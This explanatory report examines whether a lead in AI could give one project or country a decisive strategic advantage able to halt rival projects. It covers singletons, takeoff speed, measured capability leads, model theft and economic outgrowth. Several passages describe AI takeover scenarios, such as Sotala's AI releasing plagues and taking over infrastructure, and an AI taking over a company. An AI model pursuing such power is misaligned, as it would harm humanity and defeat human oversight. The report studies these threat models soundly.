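# Decisive strategic advantage from AI, and whether it could end a period of risk by stopping rival projects

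## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what risk period is it meant to end?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might follow if machines became superintelligent, meaning that they exceeded the best human minds in nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, met by AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that humans can.

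If advanced AI can cause a catastrophe, then any project that builds it (a company, a state or a coalition working under one direction) could cause one, however careful the others are. People who worry about this care about decisive strategic advantage because a project with a large enough lead might be able to stop the others. Some writers see that power as a way out of the danger. Others fear the power itself, or doubt that anyone will ever hold it.

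### From the singleton to the decisive advantage

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage for a reading group as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a related idea, writing up remarks he had first published in 2002. A singleton, a term he borrowed from set theory, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, as would a moral code whose followers enforced it everywhere. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

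Both the hope and the fear in the present debate go back to that seven-page paper, where a "decisive technological advantage" already appears in two roles. Bostrom first lists it as a danger, because one state, clique or individual could use superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. A singleton that existed beforehand could prevent this. Later in the paper, a "decisive lead" is a route to a singleton, because its holder could use its superiority to keep others from catching up.

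Having the advantage, using it and forming a singleton are separate events. In Grace's summary, Bostrom asks whether a project will attain the advantage and then whether it will use it to form a singleton. A government might have the advantage and choose not to use it, for moral reasons or because it doubts the attempt would succeed. The United States, which alone had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, is the usual example of restraint, though people dispute whether its advantage was ever decisive. A commenter on Grace's post argued that the Americans would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of world hegemony and destruction, while an AI without moral constraints or aversion to risk might accept it. Bostrom likewise thought a superintelligence more likely than a human group to use the advantage to form a singleton. Nations could also form a singleton by agreement, even if none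 of them had ever been able to conquer the rest.

Whether a technology gives a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, points out that a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The advantage also doesn't have to be purely technological. One of Grace's readers offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a small-scale example of such an advantage, since a few hundred men with better weapons had defeated millions. Others replied that European diseases, hostage-taking and large numbers of local rebels accounted for much of the Spanish success. Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, answered that an AI would find allies too, and might win a war that looked from outside like one between human factions.

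A very capable AI system does not necessarily give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Grace notes that copies of one system could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, because different owners would control different copies. Ownership of most technologies has been spread out in this way.

### Weaker kinds of advantage

Much of what people fear or hope from AI does not require world domination. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a position "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He reasoned that an AI that turns on its makers may have no plan to rule. It might act only to gain room to operate on its own, or protection from more powerful AI systems, and it might move too early and kill hundreds of millions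 of people in a failed attempt. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, therefore warned against focusing only on domination.

The power to destroy is not enough to rule, because a ruler needs something left to run and needs to be safe while running it. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may require security against existing and future attacks, which is far more than the ability to threaten destruction. In an example from an earlier post by Sotala, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, an AI releases deadly plagues, then uses drone factories that it has legally bought to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned human facilities. Without the rebuilding, an AI that depends on human-run power plants would lose its electricity when the people who run them died, though it might attack anyway if it expected humans to destroy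 it at any moment. Sotala adds that an AI's values affect how much ability it needs. An AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi could accept any number of deaths, whereas one that cared about the happiness of living people would have to find gentler methods, which may be harder.

To end a period of risk, an actor needs enough power to stop all rival projects while continuing its own, which we will call a halting advantage. This requires neither mass death nor full domination. Govind Pimpale's definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* is close to this, although he keeps Bostrom's term. He says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues its own development.

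Unlike Bostrom, Pimpale includes the will to use an advantage in his definition, because a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly be decisive. The same weapon may therefore be decisive for one owner and useless to another. For example, a terrorist group might accept a pathogen that killed 99 percent of humanity and spared a chosen few, but a democracy could not plan on using one. His definition also covers peaceful means, such as an enforceable treaty that set up a joint international AI laboratory and strongly punished countries that defected. The collective leadership of that project would then hold the advantage. Bostrom's practice of separating ability from will still has some merit, because it leaves room to ask why a holder might hold back. This report therefore uses "halting advantage" to mean the ability alone.

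How much weaker this is than a decisive advantage depends on how broad the halt is and how long it lasts. Pimpale argues that an actor which permanently stops its rivals from attacking and developing technology, while continuing to develop its own, will eventually dominate the world. That seems right for such a broad, permanent halt, but a leader that only kept others from building very large AI systems for ten years would leave them their armies, their economies and most of their science.

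### Three test cases

A group that has engineered a pathogen able to kill most people, but has no means of governing the survivors, has a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. It probably lacks a halting advantage too, because releasing the pathogen would stop not only rival AI projects but also the chip factories, power stations and staff that its own project depends on. Its best hope is to threaten a release unless everyone stops. The threat works only if others believe it and cannot find the group first, and it must keep working for as long as the halt lasts. An AI that could run its own factories would be better placed than any human group. A commenter on Sotala's post observed that this obstacle shrinks as more of the world's infrastructure is automated.

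A state that produced most of the world's output would have the opposite problem if a rival could still devastate it with nuclear missiles. It could govern a great deal but could not force the rival to submit. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large AI lead could change this. In Pimpale's account, a decisive advantage has to remove at least one of the conditions that mutual deterrence depends on: leaders who are able and willing to order retaliation, weapons that survive a first strike, and damage that the attacker cares about. Economic output alone removes none of these, though it might pay for missile defences or shelters that would.

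It is harder to say whether this rich but vulnerable state has a halting advantage. A nuclear threat is believable when the threatening country's survival is at stake, but less believable as a response to a chip embargo or a cyberattack that disables a data centre. The state might therefore be able to stop its rival's AI project without being able to conquer the rival, unless the rival saw the halt as the first step towards its own subjection. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses its title phrase for purely economic superiority, in which an early lead becomes a lasting constraint on a rival's ability to compete.

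Suppose a company's AI software is a year ahead of anyone else's, but the company is otherwise ordinary. It has no army, and its government can send the police. As things stand, it has neither a decisive nor a halting advantage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's post, argued that a small group with a technological lead usually sells or leases its technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. He also thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking theirs.

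This conclusion could change if progress became very fast. If AI systems do the AI research, a year's lead may mean a much larger difference in ability. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom held that a project that started just behind the leader might still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence. Pimpale expects the current generation of language models to take months or years, at best, to become strongly superintelligent, which would let several projects advance together. He also distinguishes capabilities that work even when everyone knows about them, such as nuclear weapons, from those that rivals could neutralise if they found out. A company's secret weapons would mostly be of the second kind, so the company could gain little by threatening to use them and would have to attack or do nothing.

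### The acute risk period

A halt would end what is called the acute risk period, the time during which some project could cause an AI catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The phrase comes from the strategy writing of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI turn out well. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future to the steps that would have to come before it.

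MIRI argued that people do not yet know what the best future would look like, so they need a stable period to work it out. They would also use that period to solve the alignment problem in full, so that even fully autonomous AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. The acute risk period has to end first, because people who make irreversible choices under time pressure will make catastrophic ones. To end it, somebody needs a technology that removes the risk. MIRI thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to use early AGI systems that could safely carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. Those systems would have to be aligned, and should be no more capable than the tasks require. The project that built them would need a detailed understanding of how they worked and a long enough lead to spend time on safety. MIRI supposed that anyone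 from a small startup to a multinational collaboration might develop AGI, and it knew of no project that met all its conditions at the time.

MIRI described something closer to a halting advantage, and the conditions do not include world domination. Pimpale credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, with the term "pivotal act", which here means a project's use of an aligned AI to halt its competitors.

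The reason to think the risk period lasts until someone ends it is that even if one project builds AGI and handles it well, later projects could still do worse. More of them become able to try as research spreads and computing power gets cheaper. If each year carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one shrinks the longer the period lasts. With an illustrative risk of 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 82 percent over ten years and 36 percent over fifty.

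The yearly chance could fall, though, if alignment methods became cheap and common, or if defences improved faster than attacks. Governments might also end the period together, with no project far ahead. MIRI granted that other paths to a good outcome existed and deserved some of the world's effort, but thought them less likely. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the steps on MIRI's list are what it would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well, and that some readers had mistaken them for MIRI's own plan. A reader could therefore accept every step and still think a good outcome unlikely.

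### The argument in six premises

The case for ending the acute risk period through one project's lead comes to this:

1. One project gets far ahead of all the others.
2. Its lead in AI becomes economic or military power.
3. That power is enough to stop every rival project.
4. Rivals do not attack or sabotage the leader before it gets there.
5. The halt lasts until people know how to build advanced AI safely.
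6. The world that results is safer than the alternatives would have been.

The argument needs all six premises to hold. If each has a probability of 80 percent, given the earlier ones, the whole argument has a probability of 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. At 90 percent each, the total rises to 53 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and the premises should not be treated as independent. A sudden, enormous lead, for example, would make it easier both to gain power and to stop everyone else, but it would also give rivals who saw it coming the strongest reason to strike early. According to Pimpale, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, accepts that a decisive advantage is possible in theory and opposes pursuing one for that reason.

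Failures at different points would also do different amounts of harm. If no project gets far ahead, none could try to stop its rivals, whereas an attempt by a project with too little power could lead to war.

The premise about safety requires two things. The leader's AI has to do what the leader intends, since a misaligned system that stopped all rivals would hold the decisive advantage itself. The leader also has to use its position reasonably well. Bostrom was already worried about this in 2005. When one state goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as models for reform, but a bad singleton has no others around it to do this.

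### Who accepts the argument

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published statements by AI researchers, executives and commentators according to what they expect from the technology. Under what the paper calls the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence keeps control of it, gains a decisive strategic advantage, and can stop all other AI programmes by threat or military action. The paper's clearest example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. He would like the United States, once its victory is evident, to offer China non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. The paper also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,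 on turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage. Advocates of racing seldom use the term "decisive strategic advantage" themselves, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out, so the premise is often implicit.

Holders of the extinction doctrine, including Yudkowsky, largely agree about the speed and power of AI and expect humanity to lose control of it. They can accept that the first superintelligence would stop every rival but deny that this would make anyone safer. The replacement doctrine is a looser family of views, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun is a clear example of someone who holds one. On these views, AI takes over many human tasks but doesn't give any one actor military technology that can defeat all the others, so the argument fails at the step where a lead in AI is supposed to become power.

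This is a useful summary of the positions, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each one, because Amadori and colleagues collected quotations and did not run a survey. They also have their own view, and end by urging international coordination. They concede that many experts hedge. Amodei, for example, appears under both dominance and replacement, and he has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent.

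Christiano's dissent doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, since one can expect AI to transform the world and still expect it to spread, as other technologies have, before any one group can use it to dominate. Grace thought in 2014 that few people believed a single project would get to dictate the future, and that many of the doubters were really doubting a sudden jump in capability. MIRI's position doesn't fit neatly either, because MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult but still thought a good outcome would most likely come through one careful project with a technological edge. Amadori and colleagues count Yudkowsky among the clearest examples of the extinction doctrine, but he also coined the term "pivotal act".

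## Could one project get far enough ahead of the others?

Bostrom's answer depends on whether the takeoff, the time AI takes to get from about human level to superintelligence, is shorter or longer than the usual time gap between the leading project and the next. If the takeoff is much shorter, the leader finishes it before any other project starts its own. If it is much longer, several projects go through it at the same time and none is ever far ahead.

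Suppose the second project is six months behind. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, the rival's AI is still below human level when the leader reaches superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the rival's system is nearly as good as the leader's throughout. Between these extremes, the gap also depends on when the progress comes. If the takeoff lasts a year and most of the gain comes in the last two months, a rival six months behind is still in the slow part when the leader finishes.

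Bostrom expected progress to speed up after what he called the crossover, the point at which the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. Grace noted in her reading group that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A project can't easily get ahead by using research that everyone can read, so a sudden lead would have to come from the AI's own work or from something the project has kept secret.

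### Close followers

Christiano expects no sudden jump and has described the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues against a case that people build on this slogan. Their case is that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and that ideas spread through trade and theft. There would therefore always be other projects whose AI is only slightly weaker, and they could band together against the leader.

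According to Grace's discussion, a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader thought this requirement too strict, because a project might need to beat only the world's armies, or might steal faster than the world economy grew. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

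He allowed one exception. If AI research grew quickly from a small part of the economy to most of what mattered, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this fairly unlikely, and less likely still if people talked openly about where AI was heading. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. They disagree mainly about how fast and surprising the change will be.

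People who expect a sudden jump in AI ability often point to humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same design, although only humans have developed industrial technology. This suggests that a small improvement in design can greatly increase what a mind can do. The usual reply is that evolution did not select for engineering ability, so chimpanzees are a poor guide to what a slightly worse design could have achieved. AI companies do try to make every version useful, which should make progress smoother. A single case can't settle the matter, and the reply depends on the assumption that the last missing idea will add about as much as the earlier ones did.

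### Kokotajlo's thirty years

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slogan but argued that a decisive advantage could still arise. He began with military history, suggesting that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of that size means about a 90 percent chance of winning. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes from thirty years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier.

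He then scaled this down. If technology moves 10 times faster than it did in the industrial era, thirty years of progress takes three years. If it moves 100 times faster, it takes a little under four months. Leads of that length are common in the technology industry. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage, even in Christiano's future.

Kokotajlo has kept the historical step of the argument, but it is less secure than the examples make it look. He said himself that he was not a historian. The Germany of 1939, placed in an earlier world that could not yet make its fuel and spare parts, would soon have run short of them. It was also a whole country, ahead in everything from engines to radios. A company that is ahead only in AI software buys its chips from the same factories as its rivals and may have no weapons.

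A project also has to keep its lead for long enough. In Kokotajlo's model, projects discover innovations and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own hoard and everything public, so the project with the largest hoard has the most innovations to use, even if the others together discover far more. If innovations speed up research, that project's hoard also grows fastest.

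Kokotajlo had to explain why one AI project might gain a decisive advantage when no country did during the Industrial Revolution. He recalled that Britain banned exports of its early machinery, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. He thought a single project could guard its secrets more easily than a national economy could, and that spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. He also did not expect investors to suddenly demand quick profits, since DeepMind's parent company had covered its losses for years. Rivals might pool their research and shut the leader out, but he expected this to be harder than an ordinary trade embargo because he thought AI progress depended on a few gifted people talking face to face. That expectation is doubtful if progress depends more on computing power and data, which allies can pool.

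In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet". The front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, though his own multipliers give only 5 to 50 years. His historical argument calls for a thirty-year lead, so progress would have to be 60 times faster than in the industrial era for six months to be enough.

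### The mistake

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Many readers had disputed his claim that a project could hold its lead, but as far as he could tell, none had found this error.

He explained it with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If every project relied only on its own discoveries, the leader's advantage in time would likewise stay the same. In practice, a leader might make 10 percent of its progress in-house and get 90 percent from public research, which he compared to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars then grows only slightly while their speed rises a lot, so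 the gap in seconds shrinks.

A three-year lead therefore shrinks when everyone innovates faster. If the pace rises tenfold, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo's review compares this to turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead in the twentieth century, which nobody managed.

The effect of a speed-up depends on who gets it and when. Suppose a leader is four months ahead when its AI makes its research ten times faster. The rival continues at the old pace and reaches the same point four months later. By then, the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. If the rival now speeds up tenfold too, it will need four months to reach the leader's current position. The gap in calendar time is therefore still four months, but the gap in ability has grown from 4 months of old-pace progress to 40.

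The table shows this case and three variations one year after the leader's speed-up. The calculation assumes the speed-up stays at tenfold and nothing else holds either project back.

| What happens to the rival | Gap in months of old-pace progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position |
|---|---|---|
| It speeds up on its own, four months after the leader | 40 | 4 months |
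| It steals the leader's system after two months and has it running a month later | 10 | 1 month |
| Public research speeds up both projects on the same day | 4 | 12 days |
| It never speeds up | 112 | 9 years and 4 months |

In the second row, the thief starts with a system that is a month old, and at ten times the old pace, a month brings as much progress as ten months did before. The third row is an extreme form of Kokotajlo's wind. The gap in calendar time grows only in the last row, where the rival may lack the computing power to run a research effort of this kind or may never learn how the leader does it.

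Even the 40-month gap in the first row is far short of thirty years. With a four-month lead, both projects would have to work at 90 times the old pace for the gap to reach thirty years. At ten times the old pace, the leader would need to start three years ahead.

A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the power to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. He replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky". Both seem to matter. A larger lead in ideas gives the leader better technology, and the lead in time is how long it has to use that technology before rivals catch up. Forty months of extra progress in weapons design is of limited use to a project that needs a year to build the weapons if its rivals will catch up sooner than that.

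Kokotajlo's revised view is that leads shrink automatically to the extent that many projects share in the progress, which works strongly against a decisive advantage. He still thought that one company would probably have enough of a lead if it was doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also still expected spying to speed up less than technology, which he thought probably made a decisive advantage more likely in this transition than in earlier ones, but he wasn't sure this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

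Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than Kokotajlo had assumed. Christiano agreed that a major world power could eventually get far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a smaller body, such as a company, could do it. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He had imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, helped by its own technology, rather than fighting the United States, and usually after AI systems had taken over the company.

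### How large are the leads now?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch uses the index to compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. Epoch's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months, or about 7 points. The two estimates are not good evidence that the gap widened, because points from different editions of the index are not comparable. In October, Epoch described 7 points as about the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but its later table puts those two models less than 3 points apart.

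The distance between the leading companies is smaller. By the scores in Epoch's 2026 table, first place changed hands six times among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI between July 2025 and March 2026, and no company held it for much more than three months. Some of these changes mean very little. xAI's Grok 4 passed OpenAI's o3 by less than 0.2 points, when the margin of error on each score was several points. But a ranking that measurement error can reverse is a sign that no company was far ahead, at least with its released models. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day that scored less than a point apart.

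The same table suggests that the United States leads China by roughly five months. The highest-scoring Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was released in April 2026, five months after the first American model with a higher score, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is largely a lag of China behind the United States.

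In some fields the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. The lag was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The cyber figure matters more here than the overall average because one way a leader might stop a rival is by breaking into its computers.

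These lags measure how long open models took to match earlier closed ones, so they can hide how far ahead the newest closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, in June 2026. The best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. The newsletter Interconnects argues that indexes of this kind overstate the ability of open models, and that the best closed models keep becoming capable of valuable new tasks, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". It predicts that open models will stay close in coding, where public data is plentiful and a program can check the answers.

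None of these comparisons includes systems that companies have built but not released. If the leader stopped releasing its best systems, its lead would grow without showing up in any public index, and outsiders would learn of it late. The public record therefore can't rule out a larger lead inside a laboratory. It does make a lead of several years look unlikely, because a company that far ahead would have had to hold back far better systems while competing for customers with worse ones.

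Current measured leads range from a few weeks between the top companies to about seven months between closed and open models in cyber capabilities. By Kokotajlo's measure, a seven-month lead would equal a thirty-year lead at the industrial-era pace if research moved about 50 times faster than that, and if the leader kept all seven months while its research sped up.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

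The main reason to expect anything like a fiftyfold increase is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Grace asked her readers why this improvement should be explosive when invested money, which also produces more of itself, grows at a steady rate. One answered that using intelligence to redesign intelligence is a new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. Another answered that by the time someone invents a new AI technique, the world usually has far more computers than the technique needs, so it can spread without waiting for new factories.

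Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the first doubling of its research ability takes a year. It then works twice as fast, but the next doubling needs more work because the easy discoveries are gone. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before. If each needs 1.5 times as much, the second takes 9 months and the third under 7, and the total time never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down.

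In the accelerating case, a short lead in time becomes a very large lead in research ability. A month before the 48-month limit, the leader has completed 13 doublings. A rival that started four months later has completed 7, so the leader's research ability is 64 times greater. Real projects would run into obstacles well before this, because experiments take time and need computing power, but by then the gap might be wide enough for the leader to act.

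Partial automation speeds up research much less than full automation would. If AI does 80 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes at most five times faster. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work instantly. The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is therefore weak evidence of how fast its research is going, unless one also knows how long the remaining work takes and whether writing code was the bottleneck.

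Epoch's index gives a rough outside check. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score in its table rose by about 12 points, with about half of the rise in the first seven months and half in the last five. That could be a slight acceleration or noise, but it is far from a tenfold change. Even so, AI might already be speeding up research considerably, with harder problems and slower experiments offsetting the gain. Or companies might have kept up the pace only by spending more on chips and staff, in which case the underlying progress in ideas was slowing. A loop could also look ordinary a year before it became self-sustaining, as the first doubling does in the example.

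One of Kokotajlo's readers argued that ideas get harder to find in each field separately, so projects that pursue different abilities will see bursts of progress at different times. One project might then be far ahead in cyber operations and another in robotics, with neither ahead overall. A project might be able to halt its rivals with a lead in just one ability, if it is the right one, but it would probably need leads in several to dominate the world.

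### Secrecy and theft

A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them gets most of what the developer paid for. A lead in AI is therefore easier to steal than a lead in steelmaking. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that China has a clear path to being competitive, at least until American laboratories drastically improve their security. His case for winning the race depends on a level of secrecy that he thinks the laboratories lack.

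Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb, as Kokotajlo pointed out. This suggests that a lead can survive espionage, but much of that time was spent producing uranium and plutonium, which a thief who takes an AI model does not need. The thief does need enough chips to run the model and engineers who understand it well enough to improve it. Stealing only the model would provide the leader's current capabilities but not its method of making the next version.

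Faster progress helps the leader because stolen copies go out of date sooner. If research moves at ten times its old pace, a copy that takes three months to steal and put to use is behind by what used to be thirty months of progress. The rival therefore needs either a steady supply of copies or the research methods themselves. But if the stolen system can do AI research, it may give the rival the same speed-up that the leader has. The rival would then stay three months behind, and a single theft would have made a close follower of a project that would never have caught up.

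AI may also make theft cheaper. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Defenders can use the same tools to find and close such holes, and a leader with better AI than the thief should have an advantage in doing so. But the leader has to protect every system that touches its models, including its suppliers' systems, and fixing software doesn't stop employees from helping a thief. The leader might trust fewer employees once AI did most of the research, which would leave fewer people to bribe or persuade.

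Some leakage doesn't require theft. Rivals can hire a company's researchers, and they can train their own models on the answers that its models give to paying customers, a method known as distillation. The company could prevent distillation by selling nothing, but according to Kokotajlo's review, a project that hoards its innovations gives up income, and projects that sell theirs may overtake it. As a compromise, the company could sell AI services without revealing how they work, though this doesn't prevent distillation. A government could avoid the problem by funding a secret project with taxes on everyone else's AI, which is another reason to think that a state is better placed than a company to build and keep a long lead.

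## Could a lead in AI grow into economic dominance?

A project ahead in AI software still has to turn its lead into power over other projects. One peaceful way would be for its country to become so rich that no rival could afford to compete. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could grow to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this and calls his conclusions tentative.

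### How a larger economy could pull away

Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. If American output is eight times British output, it will still be eight times as large after both have doubled. Davidson thinks this could change after AGI, once robots can do physical work too. At present, a country can invest its output in more machines but can't use it to produce more workers. When machines do the work, a country can use its output to add more labour, which produces more output, and its growth rate rises as its economy gets larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

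He illustrates the idea with a formula for hyperbolic growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so an economy 50% larger than another has a 50% higher growth rate.

Suppose two economies, of sizes 60 and 40, neither trade with nor copy each other, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The larger starts out growing at 3 percent a year and the smaller at 2 percent. After 30 years, the larger has grown tenfold to 600, the smaller has reached only 100, and the larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60 percent to about 86 percent. Three years later, the larger has reached 6,000, a hundred times its starting size, while the smaller has reached about 118, and the larger economy's share is about 98 percent. Four months after that, the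 formula gives the larger economy an infinite size. A real economy would run into limits before then, so this argument for dominance works only if growth becomes very fast before it meets them.

A lead in time gives the same result. Davidson notes that when two economies both grow at 3 percent a year, one that is 50 percent larger is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same growth path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large. Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars follows the same pattern.

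Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. Output now doubles about every 30 years. He thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, for factories as well as AI.

### Trade and the need for a majority

Countries that trade with each other grow as a unit, so the formula should be applied to trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

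Davidson gives two ways a lead in AI could grow into economic dominance. By his figures, Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If AI increased the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's eightfold, the American share would rise from a quarter to just over 70 percent, and the same increase would give China two-thirds. Britain is a weak guide because its rise took four centuries and started from a tiny share. A country with 1 percent of world output can grow eightfold by selling to the other 99 percent, but one that already has a quarter has far fewer outside customers relative to its size.

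The other way is an alliance. Davidson counts the United States at about 25 percent of world output, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, the United Kingdom at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5, which adds up to 50.5 percent. That is a majority, but his formula gives it a slow start:

| Starting share of the larger bloc | Share once it has grown tenfold | Share once it has grown a hundredfold |
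|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 55% | 75% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% |
| 75% | 95% | 99.5% |

An alliance with 50.5 percent would still face a rival bloc a third of its size after the alliance's economy had grown a hundredfold. It would also lose its majority if Canada left. So in practice the alliance would need an extra boost from its lead in AI, and would have to keep the rest of the world from getting the same boost.

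No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on companies in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes lithography machines. Davidson replies that a country producing most of the world's output could keep its majority even if trade broke down. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, the leader would still produce more than half of the total, and if its output then doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that let it keep growing faster than other countries.

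This reply depends on both sides losing about the same proportion of their output. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would be equal. The leader might well lose more, because its advantage would rest on chips, and much of the chip supply chain is abroad. Davidson later added, in an exchange with Kokotajlo, that a company like ASML could drive a hard bargain, because if the next-best AI developer is only six months behind, ASML can wait and deal with that developer instead.

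### Copying the leader

Davidson is least sure about diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others. Inventing something is usually harder than copying it, which is one reason Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century. AI developers have copied each other too. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that built on American training methods, and argues that OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing time. Anyone who buys a robot or a chip can also take it apart to learn how to copy it.

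A government could try to block all this, but its own companies would work against it. A company that sells advanced technology abroad keeps the profit, while the whole country bears the loss of its lead. The government would have to ban many profitable sales and accept a lower national income in return for a larger share of world income.

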